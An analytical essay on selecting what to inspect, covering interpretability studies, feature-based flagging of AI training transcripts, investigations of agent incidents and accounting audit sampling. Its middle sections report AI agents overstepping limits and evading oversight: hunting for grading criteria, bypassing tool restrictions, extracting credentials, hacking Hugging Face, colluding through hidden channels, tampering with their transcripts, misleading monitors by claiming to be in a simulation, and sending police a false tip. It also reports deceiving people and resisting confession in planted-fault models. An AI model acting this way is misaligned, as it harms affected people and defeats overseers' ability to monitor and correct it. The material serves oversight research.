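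Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used diffing for that purpose and extended it to models with different designs. They trained one network to represent two models, reserving some features for each model and sharing the rest. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known to look for.

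Most of the features the method marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this and recommend the method for a first screening, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. They could measure the trade-off only in artificial data with 2,048 known concepts. In that test, their network found more of the truly exclusive concepts than older designs did, but usually raised more false alarms.

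They also trained the network three times from different random starting points. The Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two of the three runs. A team that trained the network only once might therefore have missed that feature, however carefully it read its list. Repeating the training is expensive, but it is one of the few ways to find gaps in a list without knowing in advance what is missing.

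### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Finding parts of a model that predict a behaviour is easier than finding where the behaviour happens. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of neurons, which they called H-neurons, both predicts and influences hallucination (stating things that are false or unsupported). Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the work in September 2026 on two versions of Google's Gemma model, with stricter labels and extra checks (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*).

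The researchers asked each question ten times and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart from the activity of 348,160 neurons, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to exactly zero. Between two and nine neurons had nonzero weights, depending on the model and the set of questions. For the standard Gemma model, the classifier ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a correct one 97% of the time on biomedical questions, 81% on trivia and 63% on web questions, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier therefore did better than guessing on all three sets, although leaving out the questions the model sometimes got right probably made the task easier.

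The checks on location gave a different picture. Of the 22 neurons selected for that model across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. The penalty explains how this can happen. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity, so that a weight of 1 on either predicts as well as a weight of 0.5 on each. The classifier's penalty adds up the sizes of the weights:

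1 + 0 = 0.5 + 0.5

Including both neurons therefore brings no benefit, and when they are nearly identical, small chance differences in the data determine which one gets the weight. A penalty on squared weights would favour splitting the weight between them, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1². When Cavus and colleagues switched to that penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, the new lists included at most a quarter of the original neurons, and none for the web questions.

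The choice of neurons also depended on the training sample. When the researchers redrew the training data at random, two lists of about ten neurons for the trivia questions typically shared around six. No neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets of questions. Yet a classifier trained on trivia still did well on biomedical questions, which suggests that information about hallucination is spread over many neurons and that different small groups of them can capture it.

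Cavus and colleagues also silenced the selected neurons. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and the accuracy of its medical version on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes were statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the neurons have a real but modest causal effect. That seems a little generous, because Gemma's accuracy also fell, to 48.2%, when random neurons from the same layers were silenced. More than half of the original fall may therefore have nothing to do with the selected neurons, and the significance test compared silencing them with leaving the model unchanged. If the neurons produced hallucinations, silencing them should have made the answers more accurate. Some may instead track correct answers, since the researchers kept every neuron with a positive or negative weight. They did not test whether silencing the neurons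 harmed the model's general abilities.

Someone who only wants to flag doubtful answers can use any of the correlated neurons. But the nine neurons may be a few arbitrary members of a much larger group, which matters to anyone who wants to remove the fault by editing them or to study them to learn how hallucination works.

### Proposals for auditing interpretability claims

Even careful researchers can reach different conclusions about the same behaviour. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024), that gave contradictory accounts of how a network performs a mathematical operation. In 2025, a third paper found that both were partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare directly. Such a disagreement is discovered only if a second team studies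 the same behaviour, which seldom happens with a one-off finding about a commercial model.

Lan and colleagues list common errors and a check for each. Researchers who may have picked favourable examples should test their claim on random or complete data and report the failures. They should also run their method on a null case, such as a random model, to check that it finds nothing. They should follow up correlations with interventions. Even a small choice, such as measuring an effect on probabilities instead of on the raw scores behind them, can reverse the ranking of the most important parts.

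Lan and colleagues want these checks to grow out of a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that would not fill a paper, and where guidelines change as evidence comes in. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, and warn people following the claim if one of these turns out to be false. One objection is that nobody needs a guideline if steering a feature works in practice. They answer that someone still has to define "works" and choose the tests, which may leave out the cases that matter. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The platform has no active user community yet, so its benefits are speculative, but several of the checks are easy enough to use now. Each of the three that Cavus and colleagues ran on a single set of questions takes little more than refitting the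 classifier.

### Interventions and the parts nobody listed

Developers of these methods mostly agree that a list of features proves little by itself. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must test by changing the features in the real model. Patel and colleagues take the same view, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend screening first and verifying afterwards. Testing is a good answer to the objection that a list contains false alarms, because researchers can drop any feature that has no effect when they strengthen or remove it.

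The tests are sometimes easier to pass than they sound. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72, across 20 prompts, between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect of switching the first feature off. But when attention is held fixed, a direct connection in the graph is almost certain to pass, since the test uses the same connection strengths as the graph. The real test is whether the change then carries through to later features and the output. The researchers often had to push a feature well below zero to get a visible effect, and they usually reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. Their predictions were fairly good for effects a few layers later but became much worse over many layers.

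An intervention can also make an important feature look unimportant. Chen and colleagues found that removing a single feature often had no effect, because other features did the same job or compensated for the loss. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a measurable effect when removed alone, so a ranking based on single removals was no better than chance after roughly the first 200 features.

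Researchers don't test the features they leave off the list, but they can estimate how much the list misses. They can remove every listed feature and see how much of the behaviour remains, as in the replication on open models, where some misalignment survived. Or they can keep only the listed features and see how much of the behaviour returns, as Chen and colleagues did when 200 features restored 43%. Both tests can show that something is missing without identifying it. The first can also mislead, because a backup that becomes active only when the listed features are removed will look like a cause the researchers overlooked.

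Steering a random sample of unlisted features would again give an upper bound. If steering 300 features from a set of two million had no effect on the behaviour, a reviewer could be 95% confident that at most 1% of the set would affect it when steered alone. That 1% could still be 20,000 features, and the test would not detect features that work only in combination. All of these tests also need a behaviour to measure. If a fault has not yet appeared in anything the model wrote, nobody knows which score to watch while steering, and the first clue is more likely to come from the model's transcripts.

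## Case reports: choosing which transcripts to read

Transcripts are easier to read than features, but developers have far too many to read them all, so software usually selects which ones a person will open. Features can help with that selection. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a procedure that directs people to transcripts in which certain features activate.

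### From an alarm to a reading list

Anthropic ran the procedure on transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The researchers first listed concepts to watch for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness (recognising that a situation is a test) and reward hacking (earning the reward through a flaw in the scoring). Software found features matching each concept by comparing pairs of texts that differed in that concept. The researchers also added notable features they had found while investigating individual transcripts.

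Anthropic's researchers then sampled transcripts at intervals during training. For each transcript, software recorded a chosen feature's highest activation and flagged the transcript if that activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. The researchers used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into clusters, and discarded clusters where the feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about a liar. They then filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour and read the most worrying ones themselves.

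Each step uses a different cue and can lose a different kind of fault.

| Step | Cue | Faults that could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Choose features | Familiarity, since the team lists what it already worries about | Those that nobody listed, or for which the autoencoder has no feature |
| Sample transcripts | None, if the sample is random | Those that occur only outside the sample |
| Flag the top 1% | Size of the highest activation | Those that activate the feature only moderately, even if they do so throughout |
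| Discard dull clusters | An easy, innocent explanation | Real faults grouped with harmless transcripts that look similar |
| Read the worst clusters | A pointer from the earlier filtering | Those that look mild, or that the reader does not recognise |

Anthropic did not estimate how often any of these misses happens, and gave no figures for how many transcripts it sampled or read.

The top-1% rule mainly controls how much there is to review. If new transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature flags about 1% of them, whether or not anything is wrong. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a fault and a feature flags 80% of those, a million transcripts would include 100 faulty ones, and 80 of them would be among the roughly 10,000 flagged. Faults would be 80 times as common among the flagged transcripts as in the whole sample, but more than 99% of the flags would still be false alarms.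 Most of the remaining selection therefore happens during clustering and filtering, which depend a good deal on Claude's judgment.

Using the highest activation also favours long transcripts, because a feature has more chances to reach a high value in them. Suppose each stretch of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold for no interesting reason. For a transcript with n such stretches,

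P(flagged) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 1% for 1,000 tokens, 10% for 10,000 and 63% for 100,000. Activations in neighbouring stretches are not really independent, so the true effect would be smaller. A team could largely remove it by comparing each transcript with others of similar length.

### What the alarms found

Anthropic describes three of the many flagged episodes. In one, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another, the model could not complete a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active at the time.

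The third case began with a bug in the training task. The model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated while it considered this workaround. The solution was valid, so a reviewer who looked only for failed tasks would have had no reason to read the transcript. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could encourage it to ignore other restrictions.

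The researchers present these episodes as case studies and as evidence that watching a model's internal activity can be useful during training. They had not used the method at this scale before, and they did not expect most of the problems to be unique to this model. The episodes are good evidence that the alarms can catch faults that other checks would miss. To learn what share of all faults the alarms catch, someone would also have to read a random sample of transcripts that set off no alarm.

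Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the alarms revealed, but it never trained the model directly on the feature activations. This probably helps keep the alarms informative, because a model penalized whenever its "deception" feature was active might learn to deceive without activating it.

### Strong activations and serious faults

When transcripts are sorted by how strongly a feature for breaking rules activates, some of those at the top may be ones where the model behaved well. In a separate analysis for the same system card, Anthropic found that such features made destructive actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. The features could make the model more aware that an action was off limits, which led it to be cautious or refuse.

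Activity associated with positive emotions rose before destructive actions and made them more likely, while activity associated with negative emotions made them less likely. A reviewer who sorted transcripts by distress to find destructive actions would therefore tend to open the wrong ones. Anthropic tested these effects by steering, so they are more than correlations, but it used early versions of the model.

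In one of the more alarming sessions, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed code change. The model lacked the credentials to sign it, so it eventually tried to extract them from the live memory of the program supervising it. Features for security risks were active, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the model represented its actions as explicitly wrong. The guilt feature that exposed a fairly harmless workaround with empty files might not have flagged this session.

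Sampling could also miss a model that avoids detection by misbehaving so rarely that no test of ordinary size would include an example. To see whether Claude Mythos Preview could do this, Anthropic asked it to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, in 1% of 4,000 coding tasks, or about 40 times. It never took the action without help. It did so twice when the prompt included a random identifier that it could have used to decide, and 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to make random choices. This is fairly reassuring about deliberate evasion, but sampling could still miss faults that are rare for other reasons.

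### When the monitor believes the model

Reviewers can also choose transcripts by having a second model read the first model's written reasoning. In September 2026, Anthropic tested several monitors on three of the incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated that claim as true.

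The same statements had misled Anthropic's staff in July. A monitor adds little protection if it makes the same mistake as the person reading its flags, and in this case the person would never have received the transcript. To reduce this risk, a team could have one monitor read only the model's actions and their results. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic gave them individual tool outputs from the incident without the earlier context.

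One of the live monitors looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's August post. The monitor should work well on repeats of the summer's incidents. But its results on those incidents are a poor guide to how well it would catch new types of fault, because Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong when it built and tested the monitor.

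OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company also tracks misalignment flags from one training step to the next to notice new behaviours and relapses, and uses the flags to decide what to investigate. A rise in flags can direct people to the part of training where a problem began. The flags don't rise if a fault is equally common throughout training, or if the monitors fail to detect it and so never flag it.

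### What changed over a training run

Reviewers can also use features without preparing a list of concepts in advance. In 2026, researchers ranked features by how steadily they rose or fell as models learned to play Diplomacy, a multiplayer strategy game of negotiation and betrayal. They selected transcripts by position from two training runs, one successful and one failed. From each run, they took the first six transcripts in each of the first six groups in each of 25 batches, for a total of 1,800 across both runs.

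They fed the transcripts to Google's Gemma 3 27B and recorded which of about 262,000 features activated on each token the player wrote. For each feature, they added up the activations in each transcript and correlated the totals with the batch number. Single features were often hard to interpret, so a language model grouped related ones into "meta-features".

One of these reflected the model's growing habit of role-playing as Napoleon, since it played as France. Others reflected repeated messages. The model earned 0.2 points per message, and a simple text search confirmed that it was sending duplicates. It had also begun to repeat entries in its private diary, which earned no points and which the researchers had not expected.

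For comparison, the researchers had a language model summarise the same games. It shortened each transcript from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed 36 summaries at a time into one of about the same length. Someone who read only the final summaries would read one token for every 180 in the originals. The summaries were better for finding strategies and bugs in the game software, while the features showed finer details such as switches between languages.

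The researchers then tested whether the descriptions helped anyone tell an early passage from a late one. Language models did significantly better when given 90% of the meta-features, 45% of the single features and 21% of the descriptions drawn from summaries, each tested separately. People benefited much less. In a study with 25 participants and 277 answers, most of the descriptions drawn from summaries and some of those based on features made people less accurate. Yet people who train models on Diplomacy had rated the descriptions from summaries highest.

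The researchers suggest that people struggled because the passages were short and each description came with only three examples. With about 11 answers per person, the study is also too small to support strong conclusions about any one description. Still, the results are a reason not to choose a selection method just because software can use its output. When the researchers added the ten best features to the instructions of an untrained version of the game-playing model, its average score rose by about 14%.

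### Finding the transcripts behind an attack

After an incident, investigators know roughly what happened but still have to find the relevant transcripts. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to message each other through a shared store of software packages.

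OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the selection of transcripts changed.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents had used. To check how complete this set was, they drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search. It then repeated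 the check with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, so the set of 285 transcripts could have covered at most 41% of them, however good the keywords were.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a much simpler search, which looked for the message board's location and the two letters that began every message. This search could find agents that took part without naming Hugging Face, because an agent could hardly use the board without its address. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone is also consistent with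 a figure slightly below 95%.

This covers the board well, but the check cannot detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators found signs of other channels, including files on outside services, and judged from scans of the transcripts that these channels carried a small minority of the communication. OpenAI had selected those transcripts mainly by use of the board, so the scans are weaker evidence about agents that never used it.

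The scope of the investigation also limited which transcripts reviewers read. OpenAI restricted it to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13, so it did not cover a later break-in in which agents compromised OpenAI's own computers.

### How little of it people could read

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only a million tokens long, one person would have needed 65,000 hours, or 32 working years, to read them all. Three people reading ten hours a day for the six days would have covered less than 0.3% of the text.

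The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. Software searched every transcript for 12 types of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages, and the model rated the matching passages from 1 to 5. Analysis agents then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones. People read many of the messages directly, but the agents picked most of the transcript passages that people read. People also read a few random passages and some that OpenAI's researchers suggested.

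An early, broad search for deception missed a trick in which agents made a command in their own transcript look like a different one. The investigators found examples during follow-up work and added a search for transcript tampering, which led them to at least 96 cases, in about 7% of the transcripts. The software completed several other searches, including those for large joint projects and team structures, but the investigators did not have time to read much of the output.

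The analysis agents also affected how readers understood events. One agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent description. The analysis agent that reported this did not make the deception clear, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Copies of the model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

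Humans did some of the selection. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader asked whether the emotional language in the published excerpts was typical. One of the investigators replied that excitement seemed common, but that they had been more likely to look at moments when agents made large advances. The excerpts would therefore probably lead readers to overestimate how excited the agents usually were.

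### A search that kept widening

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic reported the results of its own first review in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That review focused on security tests in which Claude was not supposed to have internet access. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic later widened the review to include tests that use live websites, its staff's use of Claude, and training tasks with internet access.

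The wider search found different problems, which Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four types: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the earlier break-ins and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

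In the best-known case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on September 28, according to the police statement in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company told the police on October 8, after completing technical checks. The police had already marked the tip as spam.

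Anthropic had published the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts on September 9, almost three weeks before it found the tip. It reported no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. The scan might not have covered the tip, or Claude might have read the transcript and judged it minor by comparison. Either way, the result applied only to serious break-ins, not to unwanted actions in general.

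The first scan's cue, a web address, also becomes less useful as the search widens. A web address is suspicious in a test that is supposed to be offline, but nearly every transcript contains one when the test asks Claude to use websites. For those tests, reviewers need a cue that separates permitted actions from forbidden ones. Submitting a form might be such a cue, but searching for form submissions would not have found the link shorteners.

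A search can also miss the case it was meant to find. Anthropic's first search overlooked the January break-in. Because Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents soon, it had left that search to an AI agent.

### Letting AI agents choose where to look

These investigations cannot show how many faults remain, because nobody knows the total. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created models with known faults to measure how often an AI auditor finds them. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a country. They used two methods to train each behaviour and two to teach the models not to confess it, which produced four models per behaviour and 56 in total.

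The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to a model, keep notes and use additional tools. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model checked whether any matched. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 attempts per model for each set, for a total of 11,648 audits.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. It easily found behaviours that appeared in nearly every reply, such as flattery. It did much worse with behaviours that appeared only in certain situations, because it often didn't create those situations. The best tools raised the success rate above 50%. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, ran them and returned every reply to the agent.

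One model gave unusually positive feedback, but only to researchers from Anthropic. A tool found this by having the model write messages that its users might send. The model had been trained on conversations with such researchers, so in some of the messages it wrote, the user claimed to work at Anthropic. When the tool sent those messages back, the model replied much more enthusiastically than it did to other users, so the auditor did not have to guess the trigger.

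Tools that examined the model's internals gave mixed results. One listed the sparse-autoencoder features most active across 50 general prompts. For a model that opposed AI regulation, the list included features for AI governance and safety policy. The agent used these to find the behaviour, which it had never found through conversation in that version of the model. Across all the models, however, feature lists gave limited help, and internal tools helped mainly with the easier targets.

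### Why useful evidence did not lead to success

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and had a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents underused good tools, often calling one five to ten times and then going back to ordinary conversation. If each call had a 10% chance of revealing the behaviour, five calls would reveal it 41% of the time, ten calls 65% and 30 calls 96%. The tools that ran many prompts at once helped partly because the agent no longer had to decide to make each further call.

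Agents also mistook noise for evidence. One tool steered models towards honesty, but the steered models sometimes gave replies that suggested a fault where none existed, and the agent spent its time on false leads. Lists of features caused a similar problem, since most entries were unrelated to the planted behaviour and the agent did not know in advance which ones mattered.

Agents sometimes saw the right behaviour but dismissed it as an ordinary quirk of the model. More prompts would not necessarily help in these cases, because the agent already had the evidence and needed to work out what it meant. The judge in the tool-only test had an easier job because it could compare the output with the true answer.

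The success rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the models. Behaviours planted through documents about the model were much easier to find than those planted through example conversations, and one of the two methods of training models not to confess made them considerably harder to audit than the other. A different mix of models could therefore raise or lower the 37%. Real faults may also be harder to find, because the auditor in *AuditBench* was looking for one planted behaviour and could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones.

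*AuditBench* did not test human auditors. The agent's habit of abandoning a useful tool resembles satisficing, and the practitioners who accepted odd charts also saw evidence without recognising a fault. But similar errors can have different causes. A person might stop because of boredom or a deadline, while an agent might stop because of its training or instructions. People can also ask a colleague what is normal for a model, which might help them most with evidence they would otherwise dismiss.

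In the Diplomacy study, descriptions that helped language models often failed to help human participants, so people may not benefit from the same tools. A tool that returns hundreds of replies may suit an agent that can read them in minutes, but a person with an afternoon would have to choose which to read.

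## Audits: what auditors pick and what their readers see

Auditors have had to choose what to inspect for much longer than AI developers. A large company records far more transactions in a year than its auditors can check, so they test some of them and give an opinion on the accounts as a whole. Auditing standards describe several methods for choosing, and researchers have tested whether auditors can follow these methods.

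In random selection, software draws the items, each with a known chance of selection. In risk-based selection, auditors pick the items that seem most likely to be wrong or would do the most damage if they were. In haphazard selection, auditors pick by hand without a rule and try not to favour any item. Under the international standard, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, they should avoid habits such as skipping items that are hard to locate or always taking the first entry on a page.

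A California tax case from 1955 shows how well a random sample can work. Gilbertson and Herron, in *Audit Sampling Methods And Juror Negligence Awards*, recount that a Sears Roebuck store claimed a refund of about $27,000 for overpaid tax. A statistician drew 33 of the 826 sales days at random and estimated the refund at $28,250, with a 95% confidence interval from about $24,000 to $32,500. The court rejected the estimate and made the store go through all 826 days, which gave $26,750.22. The estimate, based on 4% of the days, was within 6% of that figure.

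Even so, auditors have preferred less formal methods for much of the time since. In a survey that Gilbertson and Herron cite, 85% of recent sampling applications were nonstatistical, meaning that auditors did not select items at random, did not use probability theory to evaluate the results, or both.

### Picking by hand without a rule

Statisticians warned in the 1950s that people who pick items by hand might unintentionally favour some. Some experts recommended compensating with a larger sample, up to double the usual size. Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001) tested that remedy in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size*.

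*Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (*Journal of Accountancy*, 2001) is the researchers' own summary of an experiment in which 142 final-year undergraduate accounting students picked haphazard samples from two simulated populations, one of items in inventory bins and the other of vouchers. The researchers checked whether some kinds of item were overrepresented and whether larger samples reduced the problem. An item's size and location both influenced the students' choices. Larger samples made no significant difference in one population and only a minor one in the other.

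An invented example shows why doubling the sample does so little. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 vouchers are easy to reach and 1% of them contain errors, while 6% of the other 800 do. The true error rate is 5%. If an auditor is four times as likely to pick any given easy voucher as any given hard one, about half the sample will be easy vouchers, and the expected error rate in the sample is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%

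With 50 vouchers, the result typically varies by about 2.6 percentage points around 3.5%, and with 100 it varies by about 1.8 points around nearly the same figure. The larger sample mostly makes the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. The bias disappears only when the auditor has used up the easy vouchers and has to open the others, by which time the sample is close to a full count.

The participants were students, and practising auditors may be more careful. The students also picked physical items, so Hall and colleagues could only suspect that the same thing happens when auditors choose from a printed or electronic list. They tested this in three later experiments, summarised in *Haphazard Sampling* (2013), and found that haphazard samples from lists also differed from random ones in several ways. They had predicted this, reasoning that people try to save effort, try to make a sample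 look varied, and respond to differences in how the entries look.

Picking entries to save effort is probably more harmful than picking them for variety, because an untidy entry that takes longer to check may also be more likely to contain a mistake. People who want variety will avoid picking neighbouring entries, although about 92% of random samples of 50 from a list of 1,000 contain at least one pair of neighbours. But spreading the picks evenly could help catch an error that runs through a whole stretch of the list, and auditors sometimes do it on purpose by taking every twentieth entry.

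Nobody knows what chance a haphazard picker gives each item, so the auditor cannot use inverse-probability weights to correct for the uneven selection.

Large audit firms still allow haphazard selection. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts of six international firms. Five permitted it for tests of a company's internal controls, such as whether a manager had approved each payment, and only one of the five reported requiring a larger sample to compensate. For tests of individual transactions and balances, three of the six firms required a larger sample. Given the results of Hall and colleagues, the firms that require larger samples may be doing extra work that leaves most of the bias in place.

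The best remaining argument for haphazard selection is that a random draw needs a list. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, gives the example of an auditor who picks goods from a warehouse floor and checks that they appear in the records. The auditor can't draw from the records because the purpose is to find goods missing from them. But this task is close to the one in which the size and location of inventory bins swayed the students' choices. An auditor could instead draw shelf numbers at random and check everything on those shelves.

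If auditors have a list of items, they need only a spreadsheet to select from it at random. Yet the FRC found several audits in which the sampling software recorded the method as "Random" although the team had picked items haphazardly. Anyone who relied on the file would have thought the sample supported stronger conclusions than it did.

### The case for picking by risk

Auditors deliberately bias risk-based selection, for good reason. All six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues require or encourage staff to examine every item larger than the total error they will tolerate in a balance. An error in one such item could make the accounts seriously wrong by itself, and a random draw might leave that item out.

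The rule also takes little work to follow. To compare firms, the FRC used a balance of £31.5 million and a tolerance of £1.2 million. At most 26 items in that balance can be larger than £1.2 million, so the auditor can check all of them and then draw a sample from the rest. Checking the large items deals with the errors that matter most, but the auditor needs the sample to learn anything about the remaining items.

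Monetary unit sampling combines the two steps by drawing individual pounds at random and examining the item that each pound belongs to. With n draws,

chance of selection = n × recorded value of the item / recorded value of the balance

up to a maximum of 1. With 75 draws from £31.5 million, an auditor who takes every 420,000th pound from a random start is certain to examine any item of £420,000 or more. An item of £42,000 has a 10% chance and one of £420 has a 0.1% chance. Size is still the cue, but the auditor knows each item's chance and can correct for it.

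The FRC entered its example into seven firms' tools, treating the balance as high-risk with no other evidence to rely on. The tools gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items. A probability calculation gives about the same number. If £1.2 million of the balance were wrong, 3.8% of the pounds would be wrong, and the chance that 78 pounds drawn at random would all be correct is 0.962⁷⁸, or about 5%.

Size is a weak cue for finding understated or missing items because the formula uses the recorded amount. A £2 million debt that the company has entered as £2,000 has less than a 1% chance of selection, and a debt it has not entered has no chance. Auditors need other tests for these items, such as tracing suppliers' invoices to the accounts.

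Risk-based selection also depends on how well auditors judge risk. The FRC looked at eight audits in progress and at findings from earlier inspections, and found that teams rarely recorded why they chose particular items. When they did, the reason was usually a size threshold, such as everything above half the tolerance, and they didn't explain why half was the right share. Two of the seven firms gave their staff limited guidance that dealt almost entirely with size. One team did much better. It understood the balance well, chose items by risk and wrote down why.

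Judgement also affects how many items auditors test. They can take a smaller sample if they have other evidence, such as tests of the company's controls. In an FRC example, an auditor who needs 90% confidence gets 60% from controls and the other 30% from a sample. Adding the percentages seems to overstate the combined confidence. If the two tests are independent and have a 60% and a 30% chance of exposing a serious error, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, which leaves 72% confidence. To reach 90%, the sample would have to provide 75%. For the £31.5 million balance, that means testing about 36 items instead of about ten. The FRC notes that it is hard to assign confidence levels to evidence that does not come from a sample, and it found teams that had overestimated such evidence and tested too few items to draw a conclusion.

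Auditors can also lose information after finding an error. If a sample worth £60,000 from a balance of £6 million contains a £300 overstatement, the usual method projects an error of £30,000 for the whole balance. A team that decides the error was a one-off records only £300. One of the six firms prohibits this, while another reported that it happens in less than half of cases and needs no approval from outside the team. An expert at one firm told Christensen and colleagues that teams sometimes don't project an error because it looks small in the sample.

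People outside the profession seem to judge an audit by how much the auditors examined. Gilbertson and Herron gave 81 jurors and 41 students a case in which auditors had examined 1% of a company's invoices and missed a fraud. Those who found the auditors negligent wanted more than 17% examined before they would change their verdict. How the auditors chose the invoices did not affect the verdict, although damages were higher when the method was nonstatistical. A random 1% of a very large population can be better evidence than a haphazard 17%, so a reader who considers only the percentage examined could trust the wrong audit.

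### Passages that the auditor points out

An auditor's report used to be short and nearly the same for every company. In many countries, auditors of listed companies now add "key audit matters", passages that describe the issues they considered most significant and how they dealt with them. A reader who starts with these passages is guided by someone who knows the accounts much better.

In *The informational value of key audit matters in the auditor's report*, Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018) used an eye tracker to study how key audit matters affect the way people read a set of accounts. Participants received a report with zero, one or three key audit matters. The researchers also varied whether the report included an overview of the procedures the auditor had performed on each matter.

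When the report named a matter, participants reached the related notes in the accounts sooner and gave them a larger share of their attention. When it named several matters, they also paid less attention to the rest of the financial statements. Sirois and colleagues conclude that the passages have drawbacks as well as benefits, depending on how relevant the neglected parts are to the reader's decision.

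Part of this result is nearly inevitable, because someone with a fixed amount of time who spends longer on one note must spend less on something else. The passages could have led people to read for longer in total, but when there were several key audit matters, they evidently did so too little to make up the difference. The eye tracker measured only attention, and a participant who skimmed a note on pensions may have missed nothing important. To count how often readers miss a problem, an experimenter would have to plant a fault in a part of the accounts that no key audit matter mentions.

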